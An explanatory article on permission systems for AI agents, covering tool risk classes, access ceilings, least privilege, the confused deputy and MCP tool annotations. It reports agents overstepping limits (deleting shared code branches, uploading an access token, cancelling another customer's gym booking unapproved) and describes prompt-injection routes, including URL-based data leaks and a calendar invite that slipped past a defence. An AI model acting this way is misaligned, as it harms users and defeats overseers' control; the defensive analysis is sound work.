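# Risk classes for tools and access ceilings for AI agents

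## What does a permission system for AI agents decide?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step of a task and other software carries it out. The model itself only produces text, so to look up a customer or move money it needs tools, which are named operations with typed parameters that the agent can request. A permission system is software that decides whether to allow each request, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves.

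A permission system decides whether an agent, working for a particular user, may run a particular tool with particular values at that moment. Designs differ mostly in how many of these factors they check. One common design labels every tool read, write, admin or dangerous and gives each agent a ceiling, the highest label of tool it may run, with named exceptions. Other designs also check the values in the call.

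### One call, from request to result

Take an invented customer-support company with eight tools. The list of tools that an agent receives, with their descriptions, is its tool catalogue.

| Tool | Parameters | What a call does |
|---|---|---|
| get_ticket | ticket_id | Returns the messages in one support ticket |
| search_customers | query, limit | Returns customer records that match a search |
| post_reply | ticket_id, body | Sends a message to the customer who opened the ticket |
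| issue_refund | order_id, amount | Pays money back to the buyer, in dollars |
| export_customers | fields, destination | Copies customer records to a file or an outside address |
| delete_customer | customer_id | Erases a customer's record |
| set_user_role | user_id, role | Changes what an employee's account may do |
| run_sql | query | Runs any command in the database language SQL |

The company runs two agents. A support agent reads tickets, answers customers and pays refunds on behalf of the staff. A reporting agent writes a weekly summary of complaints for the managers and only needs to look things up.

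Suppose an employee types "sort out ticket 4812" to the support agent. The agent then runs in a loop, which *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) sets out step by step. The agent software assembles a context from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the catalogue and the employee's request. The model reads the whole context and produces either a final answer or a proposed tool call, here get_ticket with ticket_id 4812. Nothing has happened yet, because the proposal is only structured text. The software passes it to the enforcement point, the component that checks a call and can stop it before it takes effect. If the policy allows the call, the tool runs, and the software adds the result (say, the customer's complaint about a broken kettle) to the context. The model then runs again on the longer context and proposes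 issue_refund with order_id 7731 and amount 40, which the enforcement point also checks. A third round sends the reply, and the loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of a call.

One short request has led to three permission decisions, and the employee chose neither the refund's amount nor the order it applies to.

A refusal also goes back into the context, so the model can try something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent returns each denial to the model as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the model and escalates to the human.

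Many agents exchange these messages in a shared format, an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic released it in November 2024 and handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). At the handover, its maintainers counted 10,000 active servers, which are programs that offer tools (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The user works in an application called the host, which opens one client for each server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, the client sends a "tools/list" request to get the catalogue of tools and a "tools/call" request with a name and arguments to run one. The catalogue includes each tool's parameters and any annotations, which are the provider's own description of how the tool behaves.

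The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to implement access controls, and its *Architecture* (2026) page makes the host responsible for security policy and consent. However, the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those which include it often fail to separate permission to read from permission to update or delete. MCP gives a company a message format for connecting its tools, but the company still has to build or buy the permission system.

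### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a permission

If the developer wrote "never refund more than $100" in the system prompt, the model's proposals would respect the limit most of the time, but nothing in the model would enforce it. The instruction enters the same context as the customer's complaint and every tool result, and, as Kim and colleagues point out, every piece of the input can contribute to the output.

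Training has the same weakness. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which holds with a probability that depends on the inputs and context. If a monitor correctly denies 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can use software to automate the search for the 1% that get through.

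The check in a permission system is ordinary code outside the model. It receives the agent's identity, the tool's name and perhaps the parameters, compares them with a stored policy and returns an answer. The same inputs always give the same answer, so if the ticket's text is not among them, its wording cannot change the answer for a given call. Some products add a second model to judge calls that the fixed rules leave open, and those answers can vary. The code applies a badly chosen rule as reliably as a good one. Prompt instructions are still useful because a model that proposes fewer forbidden calls wastes less time on refusals.

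This only works if the system checks every path to the effect. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this complete mediation and requires a check on every access to every object. In the support company, a rule that forbids delete_customer achieves little if the same agent holds run_sql, because a single SQL command can erase the same record. The system also has to check actions at a level where their effects are clear. Some agents operate a web browser, and Christodorescu and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to write policy for individual clicks and keystrokes. A click at some position on the screen might open a help page or issue a refund.

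### Why an agent proposes a harmful call

Anthropic lists four causes. The first is too much initiative, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would have approved. The company's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches (the shared copies of a team's code) after misinterpreting an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A case from outside a software company became public in Australia in August 2026. An AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the gym permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

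In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by assuming a shared resource is a test copy. At the support company, an agent might call delete_customer with the wrong customer_id because two customers are named Maria Lopez.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and these redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. Conventional computers can mark a region of memory as data so that the processor will never execute it. Kim and colleagues trace prompt injection to the lack of any such separation in language models, where the next action depends on the whole context, including tool results. In their example, a user asks for a summary of the news, and the agent fetches a web page with a hidden instruction to delete all files. The agent also has a tool for running system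 commands, so it deletes them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email whose hidden prompt causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A support desk is highly exposed to such attacks because anyone may open a ticket and the agent's job is to read tickets.

The planted text does not have to contain a command to the agent. Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation instructions and follow them. The agent finds fake instructions, and following them installs the attacker's script. Because the user asked the agent to follow whatever it found, a filter for suspicious commands has little to detect.

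The last cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic evaluates every model it releases for this.

Anthropic's position is that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. An advantage of checking calls is that it doesn't require knowing why the model proposed them. But the call that deletes the wrong Maria Lopez has the same form as the call that deletes the right one, so a policy that permits the correct deletion will usually permit the mistaken one too.

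### The confused deputy

Prompt injection closely resembles a problem from the 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and let it overwrite the billing records.

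Every component worked as designed. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler acting with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was using. The user could not write to the billing file directly but could get the compiler, which had more privileges, to do it.

The support agent is in the same position as the compiler. A customer can't call issue_refund, but the agent can, and the customer's text enters the context from which the agent generates its next call. When the enforcement point checks whether the support agent may issue refunds, the check correctly passes. TechInformed reported that six national cyber agencies included a confused deputy scenario in their 2026 joint guidance on agents.

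Hardy's remedy was the "capability", and the word needs a warning. In operating-system research a capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. Hardy's compiler would have held one token for the statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output, so it could not have mixed them up. A capability class, such as read or admin, is only a label that groups tools by the harm a call could do, and holding a label proves nothing. (MCP adds a third sense, a feature that a client or server supports.)

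### Least privilege, by tool and by value

If an agent may at some point propose almost anything, it is sensible to limit what its proposals can achieve. Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They paired it with fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should refuse anything not explicitly permitted. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate work and someone complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed.

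Under this principle, the reporting agent gets only `get_ticket` and `search_customers`. An instruction planted in a ticket may still lead it to propose a refund, but the refund will not happen.

Permissions are often looser in practice. Kim and colleagues found that agents can call any tool at any time by default. The NSA describes the MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub, where users granted blanket access. The tools could obtain read and write rights across private and public repositories, so a compromised tool could copy private material into public view. Over-granting also long predates AI agents. *Least-privilege access* (Rijo, 2026) cites a Microsoft finding that organisations use under 5% of the cloud permissions they grant.

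A deeper difficulty is that "the job" keeps changing. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the request "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The least privilege for this request is access to that one issue and write access to its comment box, which nobody could have known before the user typed it. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent should lose the write access. A policy fixed in advance has to cover every task the agent might receive, so it will nearly always permit too much for any particular task.

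The support agent shows how much. It needs issue_refund for its ordinary work, so no choice among whole tools can take refunds away from it. A function-level policy allows or refuses a tool whatever the parameters of the call. A parameter-level rule also tests the values:

```
Function-level:   support agent may call issue_refund
Parameter-level:  support agent may call issue_refund
                  if amount <= 100
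```

The function-level policy and the parameter-level rule both allow the $40 kettle refund. If a planted instruction leads the agent to propose a $4,000 refund, only the parameter-level rule stops it. Neither stops a fraudulent $90 refund, and the parameter-level rule would stop a run of fifty only if it also kept a running total. A stricter rule could require that the order belong to the customer who opened the ticket. The call contains only an order number and an amount, so the enforcement point would need a record of which ticket the agent was working on and would have to look up the order's owner.

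Saltzer and Schroeder's example was already this fine-grained. Their airline reservation agent may cancel bookings only for passengers whose names he can supply, and the boarding agent may print passenger lists only for the flights he is responsible for. Writing such precise rules requires knowing how each tool works. Whoever writes the refund rule must know that "amount" is in dollars and must revise the rule if a later version of the tool switches to cents, because a limit of 100 would then block every refund above one dollar.

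## How are tools sorted into read, write, admin and dangerous?

With capability classes, the policy writer can skip most of the work of studying each tool. Someone examines each tool once and labels it by the harm a call could do, and the policy can then refer to the label. For instance, the company can limit its reporting agent to read tools without writing a rule about dollars and cents.

A read tool returns information and leaves stored data unchanged. A write tool creates or changes ordinary records, or sends something, within limits set by its parameters. An admin tool changes who may do what by altering a role, permission or login. A dangerous tool has serious effects that nobody can undo, or effects with no fixed limit, as when it runs whatever code the agent supplies.

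Those are working definitions, and products differ on all of them. The *Building Agents* guide for MCP Server Mattermost, which connects agents to the workplace chat software Mattermost, gives every tool exactly one label: read, write, create or delete. Its "admin" profile is the one that may delete messages, which has nothing to do with changing anyone's permissions. Lime, a coding agent, uses three classes: ReadOnly, WriteWorkspace and FullAccess. Its delete_file tool is in the same class as write_file, while tools that run shell commands need FullAccess. So an agent with permission to "write" can delete a file in Lime but can't delete a message in Mattermost.

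### Five properties behind four labels

The definitions vary because the labels mix at least five properties of a call: whether it changes stored data, whether anyone can reverse it, whether it changes authority, whether it reaches outside the organisation, and how sensitive the data is. Read and write depend on whether the call changes stored data, admin on whether it changes authority, and dangerous mostly on whether anyone can reverse it. Outside reach and sensitivity have no class of their own, and most of the hard cases come from these two properties.

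The properties correspond to different kinds of harm. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) separates read permissions from write permissions because reads mainly risk exfiltration (data leaving the organisation), while writes risk impersonation and persistence (changes that stay in place after an attack). For banks and similar firms, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes twelve classes of action, organised mainly by reversibility. It treats writing a case note as reversible, releasing a payment as irreversible, and altering permissions as both irreversible and "risk-amplifying". Judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous read-only agent is a lower risk under this scheme than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. But the scheme rates data access separately, because sensitive data can raise the risk of a read-only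 agent considerably.

Some of these properties, such as reversibility, depend on the surrounding system rather than the tool. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the harm done by agents in AgentDojo, a test environment where agents handle simulated email, files, chat, travel and banking while attackers plant instructions in the data. It counts file deletion as irreversible because the simulated drive has no restore function. If the support company kept deleted records for thirty days, delete_customer would be an ordinary write.

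A tool's reach often depends on the values in the call, since an email may go to a colleague or to a stranger. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore assigns its risk tiers, R0 to R3, to each call rather than to the tool's name. An unsent draft is R1 and an email to an outside recipient is R2. The same tool can be R0 for a narrow read and R2 or R3 when its arguments widen the effect. A label fixed in advance has to cover every call the tool accepts, so a cautious labeller bases it on the worst plausible call.

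### Why dangerous is not the step above admin

Read, write and admin form a reasonable ranking. An agent that edits customer records usually needs to see them, so a limit of write can include read without much loss. Admin belongs above write because an agent that can change roles may be able to give itself or an accomplice's account write access.

Dangerous has no natural place above or below admin on this ladder, because deleting a record gives nobody new authority and changing a role doesn't delete anything. If the company ranks dangerous higher, an agent that erases customers' records on request needs a limit of dangerous to use delete_customer, and that limit also gives it set_user_role, which it doesn't need. If the company ranks admin higher, an agent that sets up accounts for new employees needs a limit of admin, which also gives it run_sql, a tool it doesn't need.

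A better scheme ranks only read, write and admin, and treats dangerous as a separate mark that no rank includes. The company then has to allow each dangerous tool by name.

A single scale requires a decision about which property takes priority. Owiredu-Ashley puts expansion of privilege first, then reach to another party, then irreversibility. Sharing a file therefore scores 5 because it grants someone standing access, while permanently deleting one of the user's own files scores 3. That ranking seems right if the file is a confidential contract but wrong if it is a lunch menu. The order is a value judgement, and a scale built on different priorities would be just as consistent.

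### Android's protection levels

Android, Google's phone operating system, has labelled permissions by risk since its first version. The Android Developers' *permission element* page defines three main levels. A normal permission carries minimal risk, and the system grants it automatically at installation. A dangerous permission gives an app access to private user data or control over the device, so the system may ask the user to confirm it. The system grants a signature permission only to an app signed with the same certificate as the app that declared it, which usually means both apps come from the same developer.

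This scheme also doesn't rank permissions by harm alone, because the signature level depends on who is asking. Each Android level combines a degree of risk with a procedure for granting the permission, and may carry extra flags. Android's "dangerous" level is also much broader than the agent class of that name. It includes reading the user's contacts because the data is private, even though reading them changes nothing.

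Users understood Android's permission labels poorly. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and interviewed another 25 in 2011, when Android still listed all of an app's permissions at installation. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and only 3% of survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Broad headings contributed to the confusion. One participant saw the permission to read contacts under "Personal Information" and concluded that the app could get his passwords.

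Android later began asking for dangerous permissions at the moment of use, but permission groups remained hard to interpret. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that only 6.1% of users could accurately infer what a permission group covered from the information on the screen. Users also cared about the circumstances of a request, as well as the kind of access it involved. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 participants for 30 days and found that they were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they did not expect. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015), a field study of 36 people, found that participants considered over a third of requests invasive, and that at least 80% of participants would have blocked at least one request.

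Software compares a tool's class with an agent's limit the same way every time, so these studies of how people read labels matter mainly for approval prompts and for the people who choose the labels. Egelman and Wagner (2012), in *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One*, knew of no phone platform that had used user research to choose which risks to warn about, and asked 3,115 users to rate how upset 99 risks would make them.

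Android puts permission to read text messages and permission to send them in the same group. An app that has permission to read them, perhaps to pick up login codes, can add permission to send them in an update, and Android grants it without asking the user. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) examined 2.2 million apps with more than one version and found that 17% had silently gained permissions inside a group that the user had already approved.

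### Amazon's access levels

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has a scheme closer to what agent builders need, because it labels operations on company systems. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* defines five levels:

| Level | What the action does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | Shows that objects exist, without their contents | ListBucket |
| Read | Returns contents and attributes | GetObject |
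| Tagging | Changes only the tags on a resource | TagRole |
| Write | Creates, deletes or modifies resources | DeleteBucket |
| Permissions management | Controls access | PutBucketPolicy |

AWS's List and Read levels split the agent's read class in two, which is useful when a record's existence is less sensitive than its contents. Its Permissions management level corresponds to admin, and AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor any policy that includes it. AWS has no dangerous level. Creating a bucket (a storage container for files) and deleting one are both Write, so an administrator who wants to permit creation but not deletion can't rely on the level. AWS policies name individual actions, and the levels summarise what a policy permits.

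The permissions management label doesn't cover every action that can expand someone's access. In the list for its own identity service, AWS labels AttachRolePolicy as both permissions management and write, but labels AddUserToGroup and CreateAccessKey only as write. Adding a user to a group can give that user all the group's permissions, and an access key is a new credential. A company that blocked only permissions management would still allow both actions. For the same reason, the support company should ask what authority someone could gain through a tool, even when the tool's name contains neither "role" nor "permission".

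### One label or several flags

Instead of a single label, each tool can have a set of independent flags, one for each property. Five yes-or-no flags allow 32 combinations, where the classes allow four. Flags can also show that two tools differ without ranking them. One tool is clearly no worse than another only if the other has all of its flags. For example, delete_customer changes data and is irreversible. export_customers is also irreversible, reaches outside the company and exposes sensitive data, but it doesn't change the customer records. Each tool has a flag the other lacks, so ranking them requires a judgement beyond the flags.

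StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) allows each action to have a list of effects, chosen from read, write, delete, search and execute, and derives the tool's MCP annotations from that list. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) labels tools, agents and document databases with security attributes and bases its policies on them. ToolRegistry's *Permission System* describes a software library with tags such as READ_ONLY, DESTRUCTIVE, NETWORK and PRIVILEGED. Rules based on these tags allow a call, deny it or refer it to a person.

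Even when a tool carries several flags, a policy can ignore some of them, because ToolRegistry applies the first rule that matches. One example policy in its documentation allows every read-only tool before it reaches the rules that deny privileged tools and require confirmation for network access. Under that policy, a web-fetching tool tagged both READ_ONLY and NETWORK would run without confirmation, and a password reader tagged READ_ONLY and PRIVILEGED would run too. Putting the stricter rules first fixes this, but someone has to notice the problem.

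Flags also don't measure severity. post_reply has three flags because it changes stored data, is irreversible and reaches outside the company. delete_customer has only the first two, but losing a customer record is usually more serious than sending a single bad reply.

For a small catalogue, recording each tool's flags and deriving its class from them by a written rule is probably the practical choice. Policy reviewers then only have to read the class, and anyone who doubts it can check the flags behind it. Assigning a class without recording the flags is quicker, but when a tool changes, nobody can tell which of the original reasons still holds.

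### Labelling the eight tools

The table applies both methods to the support company. It assumes that erased records are gone for good.

| Tool | Changes data | Reversible | Changes authority | Reaches outside | Exposes sensitive data | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| get_ticket | No | n/a | No | No | Sometimes | read |
| search_customers | No | n/a | No | No | Yes | read |
| post_reply | Yes | No | No | Yes | Possibly | write |
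| issue_refund | Yes | With difficulty | No | Yes | No | write |
| export_customers | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | dangerous |
| delete_customer | Yes | No | No | No | No | dangerous |
| set_user_role | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | admin |
| run_sql | Possibly | Not always | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | dangerous |

Both write labels are open to dispute. Nobody can unsend a message, and *Least Capability*, a guide for people who design agents, classes sending as irreversible, separately from writing records. post_reply is still classed as write because each call reaches only the customer who opened the ticket. A tool that could email any address should be classed as dangerous.

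issue_refund is closer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classes the movement of funds as irreversible, and a company that took the same view would label refunds dangerous. Here the money goes to someone who bought something, the company knows who that is, and refunds are a large part of the support agent's job. Write is a compromise, and it is only comfortable with a separate limit on the amount.

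run_sql has to be classed as dangerous, even though most queries in practice only look things up. The tool accepts any command, so it can do what delete_customer does and, if employees' roles are in the same database, what set_user_role does too. StackOne similarly gives its run_query example the effect "execute" instead of "read".

Changing the tool would be better than arguing about its label. If the company connects it to a database account that can only read the complaints tables, the worst possible call can do less harm and the "read" label becomes accurate. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* includes database_read in its permission list but no permission to write to databases, because its model company never lets agents do that.

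A tool's name is a poor guide to its risk class. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) used keywords to sort nearly a thousand tools into three risk tiers, with 920 in low, 27 in medium and 21 in high. It put run-code in the medium tier and python_exec in the high tier, though both names suggest running code.

A tool that returns secrets can fit the definition of read. In its service for storing passwords and keys, AWS gives the Read level both to DescribeSecret, which returns only information about a secret, and to GetSecretValue, which decrypts the secret itself. AWS also offers a ready-made policy with "ReadOnlyAccess" in its name whose purpose includes retrieving secrets. These labels correctly describe state change, but anyone who has the password to an administrator's account can do what the administrator can, so the read transfers authority. Owiredu-Ashley's scale counts obtaining an access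 token as an expansion of privilege for this reason. In the four-class scheme, a tool that returns credentials should get at least the class of whatever those credentials give access to, and admin is a safe default. The support company already has a mild version of this problem because customers sometimes paste passwords into tickets.

export_customers changes no customer record either, so a strict reader of the definitions would call it read. What decides the matter is the destination parameter. Once the file has gone to an outside address, the company can't get it back, and the file may contain every customer. This is the narrow-read and bulk-export contrast that *Do I Need the Cloud?* uses to argue for labelling calls. If the company can label only tools, it can split this one in two. A tool that saves a limited set of fields to an internal folder might be write, and the tool that sends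 files outside would stay dangerous.

The last hard case is a ninth tool the company might add, fetch_page, which takes a web address and returns the page. It can leak data even though it looks like a pure read, because the request delivers the address to whoever runs the site. A planted instruction can have the agent append a customer's phone number to an address on the attacker's site, and the attacker can then read the number in the server's log, whatever page comes back. Lime's web_fetch is classed as ReadOnly and runs without approval.

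There is a direct measurement of what this mistake costs. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand into 44 local reads, 24 writes or outward actions, and one external read, get_webpage. A language model drew up a plan from each user's request, and ordinary code flagged any call that did not fit the plan. Shavit then exempted some tools from the check:

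| Exempt tools | Attacks that got through | Legitimate calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 25.0% |
| 44 local reads | 2.0% | 13.9% |
| 44 local reads and get_webpage | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Exempting the local reads nearly halved the false alarms without reducing security, measured at the step that did the damage. Adding one mislabelled tool almost tripled the number of attacks that got through. These figures come from replaying the logs of a 2024 model that was easy to hijack. In a small live trial with a newer model, none of 20 attacks worked even without the check. We can therefore infer little about current agents from the absolute rates, but data escapes the same way from any agent that follows a planted instruction.

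Read is therefore too low a class for fetch_page. Neither of the company's agents needs the open web, so classing the tool as dangerous takes away nothing they need. That class would be unworkable for a research agent that looks up hundreds of pages a day. A version of the tool that fetches only from a fixed list of trusted sites could reasonably be classed as read.

### The cost of a wrong label

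A label that is too high blocks legitimate work or interrupts people for approval. In Shavit's test, 32 of the 73 legitimate calls that the unmodified check flagged were local reads, such as listing the channels in a chat. Warnings with no real risk behind them also lead people to ignore all warnings. Felt and colleagues saw signs of this warning fatigue among Android users and therefore recommended classing more permissions as non-dangerous.

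Labelling a tool as riskier than it is can reduce security. If the company labelled issue_refund dangerous and treated dangerous as the highest class, the support agent's limit would block refunds and the agent would stop working on its first day. The quickest fix would be to raise the limit, which would also give the agent access to run_sql and export_customers.

Nobody complains about a risk label that is too low, so it can last for years. On Android, if a developer defines a permission and forgets to set its level, the level defaults to "normal", and any app receives the permission automatically. Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which such a permission exposed contacts, text messages, medical records or other private data to an unrelated app. An agent platform can avoid this error by treating every unlabelled tool as dangerous until someone has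 reviewed it.

Attackers can also look for tools that the labeller rated too low. Owiredu-Ashley tested a defence that removes risky tools from the agent's catalogue. In one run it removed send_email, but the agent still followed the planted instruction by creating a calendar event and sending the attacker's address an invitation containing the attacker's content. AgentDojo's success check covered only emails, so it recorded the attack as a failure and the defence as perfect.

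## Who assigns the labels, and can they be trusted?

The support company could label its eight tools by hand because it built them. If it connects its agents to another firm's MCP server, it gets tools it did not build, which the server's provider may already have labelled. MCP has had a standard format for such labels, called tool annotations, since March 2025.

### The four hints

An annotation has a display title and four true-or-false fields, which the specification calls hints. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines each hint and gives the value a client should assume if it is missing. The table's last column comes from *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

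| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if missing | What a client can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes no data in any system | false | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite data, rather than only add to it | true | Warn the user before running it |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
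| openWorldHint | The tool interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties, such as websites | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that can change something. Each hint defaults to the cautious value, so a client should assume that a tool without annotations may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside parties.

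A tool is "idempotent" if repeating the same call has no further effect. Calling delete_customer twice has the same effect as calling it once, but calling issue_refund twice may pay the customer twice, so a client shouldn't automatically retry a refund when the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that the hint comes without an idempotency key, a reference number that would let the payment service recognise the second request as a repeat.

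### From hints to classes

A company can turn the hints into classes with a short list of rules, applied in order until one matches:

```
1. destructiveHint explicitly set to true       -> dangerous
2. readOnlyHint true and openWorldHint false    -> read
3. readOnlyHint true                            -> review by hand
4. destructiveHint false                        -> write
5. anything else, including no annotations      -> dangerous
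```

Rule 1 applies only if the provider actually set the field. Otherwise a read-only tool that omitted it would count as destructive by default. Rule 3 catches fetch_page, which changes nothing but can leak data through the address it requests. An honest provider might annotate the company's eight tools like this:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world | Class from the hints | Class assigned by hand |
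|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| get_ticket | true | n/a | false | read | read |
| search_customers | true | n/a | false | read | read |
| post_reply | false | false | true | write | write |
| issue_refund | false | false | true | write | write |
| export_customers | false | false | true | write | dangerous |
| delete_customer | false | true | false | dangerous | dangerous |
| set_user_role | false | true | false | dangerous | admin |
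| run_sql | false | true | true | dangerous | dangerous |

The rules get two tools wrong. They label export_customers as write because an export adds a copy somewhere and deletes nothing. It has the same hints as post_reply, so no rule based on the hints alone can distinguish a reply to one customer from a copy of the whole customer list. "Destructive" in MCP means deleting or overwriting, which is narrower than irreversible, and no hint covers how sensitive the data is.

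set_user_role comes out as dangerous because it overwrites the employee's old role. That is at least cautious, but its hints match those of delete_customer, so the company can't use them to let an agent set up accounts without also letting it erase customers. A tool that adds a user to a group would be worse. It overwrites nothing, so an honest provider would mark it non-destructive and rule 4 would make it a write tool, even if the group has administrator rights. MCP has no hint for a change of authority, so the admin label has to come from somewhere else.

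MCPProxy, an existing program that passes calls between agents and MCP servers, also lacks an admin level. *Deep Dive* (Dumbris, 2026) describes how it converts the hints into three permission levels: read, write and destructive.

### Is an untrusted hint worth having?

Reviewers of the original proposal raised this question. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, thought the information would be very useful if it were trustworthy, but wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. A server can set readOnlyHint to true on a tool that deletes files.

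As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and leaves each client to decide how much weight to give them. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, most clients treat any server the user has installed as trusted.

The cautious defaults strengthen the objection. A client that follows them already treats a tool with no annotations as destructive, so setting destructiveHint to true changes nothing. Only hints that make a tool look safer change the client's decision, and a dishonest provider would fake those.

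The best reason to keep the hints is that most providers are not attackers. When the server is honest, the danger comes from an agent that has misunderstood its task or read a planted instruction, and an accurate hint helps the client decide when to stop it. Even an accurate hint would achieve little against a malicious server, because the server runs its own code whenever the agent calls get_ticket. In the blog's approach, network controls and sandboxing (running the software in an isolated environment) are meant to handle that problem.

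By March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including a secretHint and an unsafeOutputHint. The furthest developed may be SEP-1913, which Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote after their companies ran into gaps when using MCP in production. Trial code for it, kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, lets a server declare whether data is medical, personal, financial or a credential, where inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome could be. Those fields would distinguish export_customers from post_reply.

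Morrow and Reichel also lead an interest group on annotations, with members from Microsoft, Cloudflare and Nordstrom. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lets the group make recommendations but not binding changes. Its open questions include whether a few well-defined hints are better than a richer vocabulary, and whether annotations should be able to change between calls, which would suit a tool like run_sql.

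None of the proposed annotation changes has reached the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists everything new in the July 2026 version of the specification, and the list does not include tool annotations. In late November, the draft of the next version had no annotation changes either, and the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals included none of the annotation proposals. A company designing a policy now should plan on having only the four original hints.

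### Four sources of labels

The provider knows the tool's code best, but not where the tool will run. "External" could mean outside the company's network or outside a single computer, so even a careful provider can set openWorldHint wrongly for a particular customer. Providers also have a commercial reason to make their tools look safe, since users dislike approval prompts.

The organisation that deploys the tool knows whether it keeps backups and which database account run_sql uses. It usually knows less about the code, and reviewing tools takes time, so an easy option would be to rely on the provider's labels and only decide which ones to allow. In March 2026, the blog reported that no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation. It called GitHub's read-only mode the closest equivalent in production. About 17% of users had turned that mode on, but the figure doesn't show how many of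 the rest needed write access and how many never looked at the setting.

A program can also derive labels automatically. Many tools are thin wrappers around web services, where each operation has a request method. By convention, GET fetches something, POST creates, PUT replaces and DELETE removes. *Add tool annotations* (mattt, 2025) made an open-source project set annotations from these methods by default. Nobody has to label the tools by hand, so nobody is tempted to lie. However, the labels can be wrong when a service doesn't follow the convention. Many services use POST for complicated searches, which makes a harmless read look like a write. Others change something in response to a GET, such as an unsubscribe link, and this error is unsafe because it makes a write look like a read. The method also doesn't distinguish levels of risk, since creating a ticket, paying a refund and adding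 an administrator may all be POST requests.

StackOne computes the hints from each action's declared effects, so the hints don't contradict each other, but a mistake in the declared effects carries over to the hints.

The fourth option is to have a language model or an outside firm classify the tools. *RATION* (2026) has a model choose Read, Write or Execute from each tool's name, description and parameters, where Execute means starting an interaction with an outside party. Under those definitions, delete_customer and set_user_role are both Write. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) has three models rate each tool from 1 to 5, with irreversible actions and system-level permissions sharing level 4. Ji and colleagues also consider whether a tool's output may contain malicious text. In their example, a tool for reading notes gets a low sensitivity label but an "unfiltered"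 integrity label, because no trusted person has checked the notes. The "unfiltered" label would also suit get_ticket, which returns text written by strangers, although its hints don't indicate this.

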